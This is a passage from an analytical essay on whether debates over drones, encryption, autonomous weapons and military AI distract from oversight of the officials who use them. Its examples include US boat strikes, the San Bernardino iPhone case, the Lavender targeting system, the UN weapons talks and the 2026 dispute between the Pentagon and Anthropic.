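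Coverage of this war seems thin for its size, although nobody seems to have measured it against coverage of drone strikes. Other explanations are that the government announced the war openly, Iraq had asked for help, and the Islamic State had few defenders. The timing also fits the displacement claim poorly. When Cole defended his focus on drones in 2015, he had just written an article complaining that coverage of them was waning. If drones had been drawing attention from crewed aircraft, scrutiny of the crewed air war should have increased as interest in drones declined, but that increase took two more years and a long investigation on the ground.

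### Strikes on boats since 2025

On September 2, 2025, the US military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, killing 11 people. Walzer's warning about drug dealers had come true, and no NATO ally was in a position to object. The strikes soon spread to the eastern Pacific, and President Trump said the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels.

Press reports have mentioned both drones and crewed aircraft in these attacks, but the debate has been almost entirely about other things than the type of aircraft. The fiercest dispute of 2025 was over the first attack, in which a second strike killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. Members of Congress wanted to know who had ordered it and whether the order was legal. Techdirt's *The Real Reason For Boat Strike ‘Double Taps’* (2025) accused the administration of killing survivors to keep them from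 challenging it in court, and noted that the campaign had begun well before officials gave a legal rationale.

The campaign continues. On December 5, 2026, the military killed two people on another boat in the Caribbean, bringing the death toll to at least 248. An Associated Press report on the attack, published in the Jamaica Gleaner as *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), covers the lack of evidence that the boat carried drugs, the view of Democratic lawmakers and military law scholars that such strikes are extrajudicial killings, and two lawsuits by survivors or victims' families. It does not mention what kind of aircraft the military used.

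According to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), an attack on November 30 was the 73rd that the military had disclosed, so the one on December 5 was presumably the 74th. That is about 59 strikes a year. Obama's 473 strikes outside war zones averaged about 68 a year. The two campaigns are close enough in pace to compare the scrutiny they received, and only the debate over Obama's centered on a famous device, the drone.

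Without that device to distract people, critics have challenged the policy directly, as Carpenter and Carvin recommended, but with limited success. The Justice Department's opinion on why the strikes are legal was still secret on September 30, 2026, when a federal judge in New York ruled on the government's reasons for withholding it. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), which describes a case the organization itself brought, reports that the judge rejected several of those reasons and found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy". He ordered officials to give him a copy so that he could decide whether to release it.

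Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in its operations, including boat strikes, whether or not drones carry them out. According to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), which cites two unnamed officials, the report for 2025 listed no civilian deaths from boat strikes, though the strikes had killed more than 120 people that year. The administration calls all of them "narcoterrorists". This resembles the earlier practice of counting unidentified men as combatants, and it shows how a government can comply with a reporting rule while controlling who counts as a civilian. The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff of its main center for preventing civilian casualties.

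Oversight of the boat strikes has been at least as weak as oversight of the drone strikes, which counts against the displacement claim. Secrecy, a president's broad claims about war powers and a Congress unwilling to stop him seem enough to explain the weak oversight. But this is only one comparison, and Obama and Trump differ in too many ways for it to show whether the drone controversy caused the better disclosure under Obama.

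The Caribbean boat strikes also bear on Cole's argument. Drones may have been indispensable in Waziristan, but banning armed drones would probably change very little in the Caribbean, because small boats in open water cannot shoot down an aircraft and a crewed plane can attack them at little risk. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, Melissa Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, proposes a remedy that targets the policy rather than the weapon. She wants Congress to use the annual defense authorization act to end the strikes.

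## Encryption and the oversight of police hacking

Critics of drone strikes and SWAT raids worry that frightening machines distract people from the officials who use them. In the argument over encryption, police and intelligence agencies themselves call the technology dangerous, saying it hides evidence of serious crimes. Its defenders say it protects people from thieves, foreign spies and sometimes those same agencies.

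Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. With end-to-end encryption, the keys to a message exist only on the sender's and recipient's devices, so the company that carries the message cannot read it even under a court order. Device encryption does the same for the contents of a phone. Landau (2020), in *Law Enforcement Is Accessing Locked Devices Quite Well, Thank You*, explains that Apple began encrypting sensitive iPhone files in 2011 with a key that combines the owner's passcode with another key in the phone's hardware. A 2014 update extended this protection to more than 90% of the phone's data. Investigators therefore have to guess the passcode on the phone itself instead of copying the data to a fast computer and trying every passcode there. The phone makes them wait after wrong guesses and may erase everything after ten.

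That year James Comey, then the FBI's director, began warning that investigators were "going dark", or losing access to evidence they had a legal right to see. He wanted companies to keep some way of decrypting their customers' data when a court ordered it, for example by holding a spare copy of each key. Officials call this exceptional access, and opponents, who call it a backdoor, argue that hackers could use it too and that criminals would switch to other encryption software. A law requiring a backdoor would be an artifact-level rule, because it would dictate the properties of a product, while a law on when police may break into a phone would be a deployment-level rule.

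Displacement here would mean that the argument over backdoors reduced scrutiny of how police hack and search phones.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015, a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. One of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had an iPhone that belonged to his employer. The FBI seized it but could not unlock it. On February 16, 2016, prosecutors obtained a court order telling Apple to write a version of its operating system that would allow unlimited guesses at the passcode. Apple fought the order. Five weeks later, prosecutors announced that an outside company had found another way in, and the FBI soon opened the phone.

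The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) describes the FBI's search for a way into Farook's phone. Two units in the same division knew how to break into phones. The Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which mainly handled criminal cases, took charge of Farook's. One of its senior engineers asked around informally, and the unit's chief did not find out exactly whom the engineer had consulted. The chief of the other unit, Remote Operations, said nobody had asked him for help, and he thought the reason was a long-standing policy against using classified national security tools in criminal cases.

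That changed at a managers' meeting on February 11, ten weeks after the FBI had seized the phone, when a section chief appealed for any kind of solution. The Remote Operations chief then contacted a company he knew was almost 90% of the way to breaking into that model. The company had been focusing on other projects, but it gave this one priority and offered a possible method on March 16. If someone had called in December, and the company had already made that much progress, the FBI might have opened the phone before going to court.

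The FBI's leaders and the prosecutors did not know about the company when they said they needed Apple's help, so the inspector general found their statements accurate when made. The FBI disputes part of this history. It told the inspector general that a company representative had said the company developed the method without prompting. But the chief of the cryptographic unit acknowledged that he was frustrated that his colleague had brought the company in, because the case against Apple could no longer go forward.

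Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had worried that this chief knew of a solution and kept quiet to win in court. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing capability. Just Security's *A Damning Exoneration* concludes more harshly that officials did not know about the alternative "because they did not care to". The chief's frustration makes this believable, but the inspector general's evidence is also consistent with ordinary bad communication.

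This case only partly passes the attribution test. Encryption locked the FBI out, and an unprotected phone would have caused no delay. But the FBI blamed encryption for a problem that its own poor coordination had made worse.

The dispute with Apple also brought scrutiny of the FBI. It led Congress to ask about the phone, and the inspector general's inquiry began after Hess raised concerns that she and Comey might have given Congress inaccurate testimony about it. The inspector general investigated whether officials had told the truth and whether they had talked to each other, but not when the FBI should be allowed to break into phones. His one recommendation was to improve coordination, which would make the FBI better at breaking into them.

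### How much evidence encryption hides

The FBI also overstated how many phones it could not open. In January 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, said that it had failed to get into 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year. Fortune (2018) reported that May that the true number was between 1,000 and 2,000, so Wray's figure was roughly four to eight times the true number. ABA Journal cites an internal estimate of about 1,200, which officials expected an audit to change. The FBI blamed programming errors and said that it had counted the same phones repeatedly because it used three databases.

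Some of the more than a thousand locked phones could still hold crucial evidence, but encryption was not the main difficulty for most investigators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, surveyed federal, state and local law enforcement officers about digital evidence. According to ACEDS's *ACCESS DENIED*, 30% said their biggest problem was not knowing which company held the data they needed, while 19% said it was getting data from a device. *Low-Hanging Fruit*, Just Security's summary of the findings, adds that more than half named either identifying what data companies had or getting companies to disclose it. Much of that data was not encrypted.

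The survey measured which problems were most common, not which did the most damage. An officer might struggle with phone companies every week and encounter a phone that can't be unlocked only once a year, but in a murder case. Still, the survey supports the complaint that encryption gets disproportionate attention. CSIS's *Low-Hanging Fruit* says encryption and short-lived data have "absorbed most of the national attention". The main federal center for helping local police with digital evidence had a budget of only $11.4 million.

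None of this shows that oversight suffered. The survey found that help for the police, such as training and better contacts with companies, had been neglected, and more of that help would let them collect more data. *Sound Recommendations on Digital Evidence and Law Enforcement* (Kris, 2018) notes that some police officers sometimes worry about displacement in the other direction, with attention to other evidence problems reducing the pressure to do something about encryption. Both sides seem to have assumed that attention is limited, but neither measured it.

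### Rules for government hacking

The clearest statement of the displacement claim in this debate came from Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who ran the Open Technology Institute, a research and advocacy group in Washington. In *Ending The Endless Crypto Debate* (2017), he argued that the dispute over backdoors was "sucking the air out of the room" and leaving no time for three more useful discussions: rules for government hacking, the technical skills of investigators, and access to data held in other countries.

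Bankston wanted Congress to hold hearings to find out how agencies were using hacking, and then to pass a statute on it like the one on wiretaps. He also wanted Congress to consider writing into law the process by which the government decides whether to tell a manufacturer about an unknown software flaw, so that it can be fixed for everybody, or to keep the flaw secret. Secrecy lets investigators use the flaw to break into phones, but it leaves ordinary users exposed to anyone else who discovers it.

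Bankston's own history of government hacking weakens the claim that the argument over encryption was the main obstacle to regulating it. He wrote that the government had been hacking for nearly twenty years with little guidance or restriction from Congress, but Comey's campaign against encryption was only three years old at the time. An earlier fight over backdoors took place in the 1990s, but the subject was fairly quiet for most of the decade after 2000, and Congress did not pass a hacking statute then either.

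The encryption dispute, at its most intense, increased interest in police hacking. After an outside company opened Farook's phone, it was public knowledge that the FBI was paying for such methods. In April 2016 Hess had to explain to a House subcommittee why the FBI needed a third party's help. That December a bipartisan House working group on encryption concluded that weakening it was bad policy and suggested that Congress look at a legal framework for hacking instead.

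The government also acted on two of Bankston's subjects soon after he wrote. In November 2017 the White House published its rules, until then largely secret, for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. In March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets foreign police request data directly from American companies under agreements between governments. Bankston had criticized that approach, but Congress had clearly found time to address foreign requests for data.

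The disclosure rules are only modest evidence that the encryption debate helped, because the rules had another obvious cause. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack had disabled computers around the world, including in British hospitals, using a flaw that the National Security Agency had kept secret until someone stole its tools. The rules were also weak. In 2016 the FBI had said it could not submit the San Bernardino method for review because it had not bought the technical details from the company. The published rules still allowed agreements with outside suppliers to limit what the government disclosed.

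Congress did not pass the statute that Bankston most wanted. In 2016 it had allowed a change in court procedure that made it easier for investigators to hack computers in unknown locations. Some senators tried and failed to stop the change, so Congress had not simply overlooked the subject. Bankston expected law enforcement to resist new limits, and agencies kept their methods secret. Both obstacles would have existed without any argument over backdoors.

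That argument might have weakened oversight in a subtler way. Some privacy advocates defended hacking as a targeted alternative to backdoors that would affect everyone. This is reasonable, but people who tell the police to hack phones instead may find it awkward to campaign against hacking. The effect would resemble the result of the climate experiments in which a green energy nudge reduced support for a carbon tax. However, Bankston himself defended hacking and asked for strict rules on it in the same article, so advocates can do both.

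Commercial spyware, which can take over a phone remotely and read messages after the phone has decrypted them, has made such rules more important. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using spyware that posed a security risk to the United States or that foreign governments had used for repression. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon the following year. The government paused the contract for review, then lifted the pause in August 2025. Congress had not passed a general law on police hacking by then.

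### Phone searches by local police

Most phone searches are much more routine than the one in San Bernardino. An officer plugs the phone into a computer, and commercial software copies its messages, photos, location records and sometimes deleted files, often by exploiting security flaws. Officers can then search the copied data by keyword or sort it by date to reconstruct the owner's movements.

*Mass Extraction* (Koepke, Weil and colleagues, 2020), a study for the nonprofit Upturn, drew on more than 110 public records requests to state and local agencies. It found that at least 2,000 agencies had bought tools for searching phones and had used them hundreds of thousands of times since 2015, in cases as minor as graffiti and shoplifting. Landau notes that the US has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, so most had not bought the tools, although many could borrow them from a larger department.

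Of the 81 departments that responded about their policies on these searches, 40 had none, and only nine had a policy detailed enough to give officers meaningful guidance. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, but they don't need one if the owner consents. Koepke and colleagues doubt that such consent means much. They cite an experiment in which more than 97% of participants handed over their unlocked phones when a researcher asked, though only 14% of a separate group thought a reasonable person would do so.

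Koepke and colleagues argue that public attention to the rare phones police cannot open "overshadows" the thousands they can. The researchers want to make policing obsolete, so they would probably object to police searches of phones under almost any rules. That does not affect their figures on policies, which come from the departments' own replies. But they did not measure how public attention had changed.

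A few local governments did debate the tools directly, and deference to the police seems to explain their votes better than distraction does. In Rochester, New York, the police chief told the city council that a phone-unlocking device would be used only for the most violent crimes. The council approved the purchase unanimously, although everyone who submitted a comment opposed it. Davis and Santa Clara County in California had laws requiring elected officials to approve how police use surveillance technology. Officials there also approved the phone tools unanimously, and in Santa Clara the whole process drew one public comment.

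Some legislators passed stronger rules while the national argument over encryption continued. New Mexico, for example, required police to destroy information from a search within 30 days if it was unrelated to the warrant's purpose.

The best evidence for displacement comes from Congress. In late 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that senators were inviting FBI Director Christopher Wray to ask for special access to encrypted data when they should have been questioning him about the phones his agents were already searching. Time at a hearing is limited, so one topic can crowd out another, but showing that this happened would require some sign that the senators would otherwise have asked about the searches.

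The substitution test gives a clearer result. Encryption became standard on smartphones, and police kept searching them with new tools. Landau concludes that these tools end the "going dark" debate about locked phones, and that the remaining question is which departments can afford them. Las Vegas police had spent more than $640,000 on them since 2015. She may be too confident, since she acknowledges that the tools cannot open every phone, and phone makers keep fixing the flaws the tools exploit. But her evidence should worry anyone who thinks strong encryption has settled the question of police access.

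### Britain's secret orders to Apple

In Britain, a dispute over encryption has forced the government to reveal something about its own powers. In January 2025 it reportedly gave Apple a *technical capability notice*, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain rather than build a way around it. That August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had backed down, but EFF (2025) describes reports of a new order covering only British users.

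Much of the legal argument so far has been about secrecy. In early 2025 the government wanted to hide even the existence of Apple's legal challenge. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, refused, and Privacy International, Liberty and other claimants then brought their own case. Britain had also forbidden Apple to discuss the details with the US Congress, though it had let the company brief the US vice president and attorney general on the matter. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal's judges, describe a letter from two members of Congress about this restriction.

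On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a summary on the website anoni.net, the judges inferred that the government had authorized the briefings behind earlier press reports, so hostile actors would learn little from official confirmation. The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, but will probably do so in the first half of 2027.

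One question then will be whether the government can use its surveillance powers to control which security features a company offers. This question concerns the limits of the government's authority, but it reached a court because of a dispute about a product. A government spokesperson defended the notice by saying that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". To judge that defense, the public would need to know how often agencies have used Apple's help and what they gained from it, and official secrecy is the main obstacle to finding out.

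### Message scanning in the European Union

European negotiators have largely stopped arguing about encryption and now argue about who may search messages. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that opponents call "chat control". It would have covered end-to-end encrypted messages through *client-side scanning*, in which software on a user's phone checks messages before they are encrypted. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation.

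The current draft provisionally excludes encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). A temporary law, valid until April 3, 2028, lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages, and the negotiators disagree about what should replace it. Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users' messages and known abuse material, and to require a judge's approval. The Commission and the member states want broader powers.

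Parliament had already demanded targeted searches and a judge's approval in 2023, in the same negotiating position that protected encrypted messages, so its demand for these safeguards did not depend on removing encryption from the dispute. Its members worked on the artifact and the deployment rules together, which Bankston thought the American debate prevented.

Those safeguards could still disappear. Negotiators hope to finish on December 8, 2026, but by December 2 they had not agreed on important points. That day, Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported warnings from civil society groups that the talks were moving back toward more surveillance. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable, Ireland, which is leading the talks for the member states, has considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and going directly to the leaders of their political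 groups. Ireland denies contacting those leaders.

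## Autonomous weapons talks and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2014 diplomats in Geneva began discussing weapons that can find and attack targets on their own, which campaigners call killer robots. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Critics say the talks have the wrong focus, because a category limited to machines acting alone excludes the software armies already use to propose targets for people to approve. It also excludes the commanders who decide how carefully people check those proposals.

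The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic is a useful comparison because the two argued from the start about how the military could use the technology.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An *autonomous weapon* identifies, selects and attacks a target without intervention by its operator. This definition is close to the wording that a UN group of government experts agreed in September 2026, which the law professor Aurel Sari analyzes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends options, such as targets, while a person formally decides.

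The US Navy's Captor mine, which entered service in 1979, was an autonomous weapon. It waited underwater until it detected the sound of a submarine, then released a torpedo that homed in on it. Nobody chose which submarine to attack, although the crew that laid the mine chose the area. The Gospel, an Israeli system, is decision-support software that recommends buildings to bomb, and an officer approves or rejects each one.

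An autonomous weapon differs from a system that recommends targets in the human role just before the attack, not in how advanced the software is. If an army connected the Gospel to a drone that bombed each recommended building without waiting for approval, the combination would be an autonomous weapon, even though the software had not changed.

Sari thinks the agreed wording makes such combinations hard to pin down. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final text requires only that they operate together. A sensor or analysis program might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could feed information to one, and states might have to review its legality before adopting it. Sari isn't sure states intended this. Even on the broadest reading, the text covers targeting software only when the weapon it feeds can attack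 without a person's approval.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

In 2023 the convention's members asked the expert group to agree on elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch chair combined states' proposals into a draft. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 said so a year later.

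Although the talks are about a class of weapons, the draft consisted largely of rules on how to deploy them. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibited weapons that nobody could use lawfully and barred states from making or acquiring them. It also called on states to limit the types of targets a weapon could attack on its own, and the area, duration and number of those attacks. States were to keep weapons under a responsible chain of command, train operators, and investigate incidents that might have broken the laws of war.

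The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries supported it. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the machine transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It wanted each state to decide how to keep human control. Türkiye said for the record that the report's references to human judgment created no new legal standard, according to another UN transcript.

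In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report good enough to start negotiating a treaty. That decision was left to a conference of the convention's members in November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold reports that a clear majority there supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. He is not a neutral observer, since he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The conference works by consensus, and by Thursday evening all of the proposal's main provisions were in dispute.

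Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons considered a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". After Russia objected to both phrases, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and the other phrase was removed. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries now have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

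The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to four. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports on the latest one. These resolutions are not binding. The General Assembly could start separate treaty talks, as it did in 2016 for a ban on nuclear weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined that ban. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way might lack the countries best at building such weapons.

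### Lavender and the Gospel

*‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, is the most detailed public account of targeting software in use. It was published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The Gospel recommended buildings as targets, and a second system, Lavender, recommended people. Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on how closely their data resembled that of known members.

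At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One officer said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a militant.

According to the officers, the army approved routine use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found around 90% of them correct. After that, officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each recommendation. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles.

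At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is an estimate of deaths.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot compare their accounts with the army's records. Much of this disagreement is about how people used the system, and even a complete copy of the software would not show whether an analyst spent 20 seconds or two hours on a name.

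If the officers are right, commanders made the choices that mattered most. In earlier wars, the army had mainly reserved planned attacks on homes for senior militants, and officers had to build a case against each one. After October 7, it extended these attacks to members of the armed wings of any rank. That produced far more potential targets than officers could examine by hand, so they turned to software. The army also chose to bomb many junior militants at home with their families. It often used unguided bombs because it did not want to use expensive ones on people it considered unimportant.

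The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and that it had several times accepted more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. The army denied this too and said it assessed each strike individually. But in December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack had let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians per strike. The order covered strikes generally, so it would also have applied to targets that analysts found without Lavender.

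The software still mattered, much as drones did in Pakistan. Without it, the army could have bombed the homes of junior militants, but probably not so many so quickly. On the attribution test, Lavender and the rules for using it both contributed. A limit of two civilians instead of 20 would have ruled out many of the attacks on family homes, however Lavender scored the people inside.

### What a rule about machines acting alone leaves out

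Lavender falls outside the UN experts' agreed definition because an officer approved each target. The definition sets no minimum for how long a person must look or what they must check, so a 20-second glance appears to count as intervention.

The December 2025 draft asked states to counter *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. The draft applied only to autonomous weapons, whose operators may not see a target at all before the attack. It did not cover people approving dozens of Lavender's names a day, for whom the advice would be very useful.

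In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that targeting software keeps people in the process but increasingly reduces their work to "ratifying outputs". The software produces targets faster than anyone can check them and hides where the underlying data came from. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that slow checking, which armies usually see as inefficient, gives people time to doubt a target and assess whether attacking it is legal.

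The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that decision-support systems raise some issues that are "absent or under-explored" in discussions of autonomous weapons. Another SIPRI paper (2025) suggested that states may be missing a chance to connect those discussions with wider ones on military AI.

This supports the claim of disproportion but not of displacement, since the UN was not closely examining how armies approve targets before concern about autonomous weapons arose. The convention covers weapons, and any of its members can block a decision. Geo News quotes Lex International naming Israel, the United States, Russia and India among the main opponents of negotiations. Governments that would not accept binding rules on weapons that few of them admit to using would have been unlikely to accept an inquiry into how their officers choose targets.

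Concern about killer robots also seems to have brought some attention to decision-support software. A Stop Killer Robots (2026) briefing for diplomats links to Abraham's report on Lavender. The UNODA program for the experts' last session lists an event on "military AI beyond weapons". And since 2023 the Netherlands, which chaired the weapons talks, has helped run a separate series of summits on military AI in general. These steps are minor compared with a treaty, but a campaign that was drawing attention away from targeting software would be unlikely to publicize it.

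There is no treaty yet, but one might still displace oversight of institutions later. If governments promised to keep a human in control of every attack, they could point to the officer approving Lavender's names as proof that they had kept the promise.

### The case for banning some weapons outright

Supporters of a ban reply that some weapons are the problem whoever uses them. If a weapon can't tell a soldier from a civilian, no training or chain of command will make it lawful to use in a city. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points to blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before their use became widespread. It argues that autonomous weapons will be much harder to control once many armies have them.

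Russia's answer, that existing law already covers such weapons, has some force against the weakest form of ban. Banning weapons that nobody can use lawfully would outlaw very little that is now legal, though it could make states test their weapons more carefully. The proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people is therefore more important. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on December 3, calls for states to return to that proposal. Such a ban would apply even if a machine could reliably recognize soldiers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that must not be crossed", as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports. Someone who holds that view objects to the weapon itself, so better oversight of its users would not satisfy them.

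Ban supporters can also answer the displacement claim by arguing that oversight of an institution needs decisions to examine. After a strike based on Lavender, an investigator could at least ask who approved the name, what that person saw and how long they looked. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no such person. The last human decision might be that of an officer who launched it several hours earlier without knowing which people it would find. Requiring a person in the process therefore keeps oversight possible, even though it also restricts which weapons an army may have.

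This is a good argument for requiring a human decision, but it doesn't show that the decision will be careful. It also overstates how much human choice autonomy removes. Somebody still decides to launch the weapon, where, against what kind of target and for how long. The December draft tried to regulate those choices, and an investigator could examine them. They may explain nearly everything about an attack by a mine that reacts only to submarines in a patch of open sea, but they would explain much less about why a particular person died when a weapon spent a whole day hunting people in a town.

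### Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the two were in dispute over its terms. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions beyond those in law. Its officials said they did not intend to use Claude illegally and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

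Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons on February 26. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the country might one day need fully autonomous weapons, but he said current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

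The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Officials had previously used such designations against companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

The government issued the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic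 had told the courts that it could not alter or switch off a model already running on the military's classified networks. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon has the better claim to make the rules for military AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier set its own conditions, the armed forces would have to work around many different private policies. The next company might set conditions that Anthropic's supporters hate, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally.

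The Pentagon itself wrote most of the rules it offered as reassurance. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. In the same year, the United States was helping to weaken the text in Geneva. A company might reasonably doubt that limits will last when the customer can change them and has declined to make them binding.

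Anthropic's case is strongest on the narrower question of whether it had to sell. It presumably knows better than its customers how Claude fails, and a company that announces its conditions in advance leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere. The Pentagon did so within hours, when OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI said its terms ruled out the same two uses, although the contract let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The argument that elected officials should decide how to fight justifies ending a contract over unacceptable terms, but it is a much weaker justification for trying to stop other companies from doing business with the supplier.

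Contract terms are also a poor substitute for public oversight, even when the supplier means well. The supplier usually can't see what happens on a classified network, so it may never learn that a customer has broken the terms. It can drop them in the next negotiation. The terms also do badly on the substitution test, because they cover only one company's product and the customer can do the same thing with another's.

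Anthropic's condition also had almost the same scope as the diplomats' talks in Geneva. It covered weapons that act without a person, so the military could still use Claude to help people choose targets. Reports soon followed that Claude was part of Maven, the American military's targeting platform, during the strikes on Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey report that the platform has since added Grok, a model from xAI.

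So an argument about use rather than a frightening machine did not automatically lead to close scrutiny of the institution. The courts examined whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully, but they were not asked how carefully officers check targets suggested by an AI model. The dispute did help bring military AI before Congress. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would put limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and it could set a minimum standard for human review, which neither Anthropic's terms nor the Geneva definition contains.

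## The Minab school strike and the argument over Claude

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. That morning, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school week was just beginning, and families were rushing back to collect their children, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).

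Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, including 168 children, while Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan cites Bloomberg's figure of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The monitoring group Airwars, which publishes victims' names and ages, helped the Associated Press document more than 100 dead schoolchildren, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The variation isn't only a matter of some counts covering just children, since Iranian state media's figure for children alone is higher than the UN mission's total.

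Many people quickly suspected Claude. The press had recently reported that the US military used it in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was still in the news. If the displacement claim is right, the argument about Claude should have drawn some scrutiny away from the people who chose and checked the targets.

### How a school stayed on the target list

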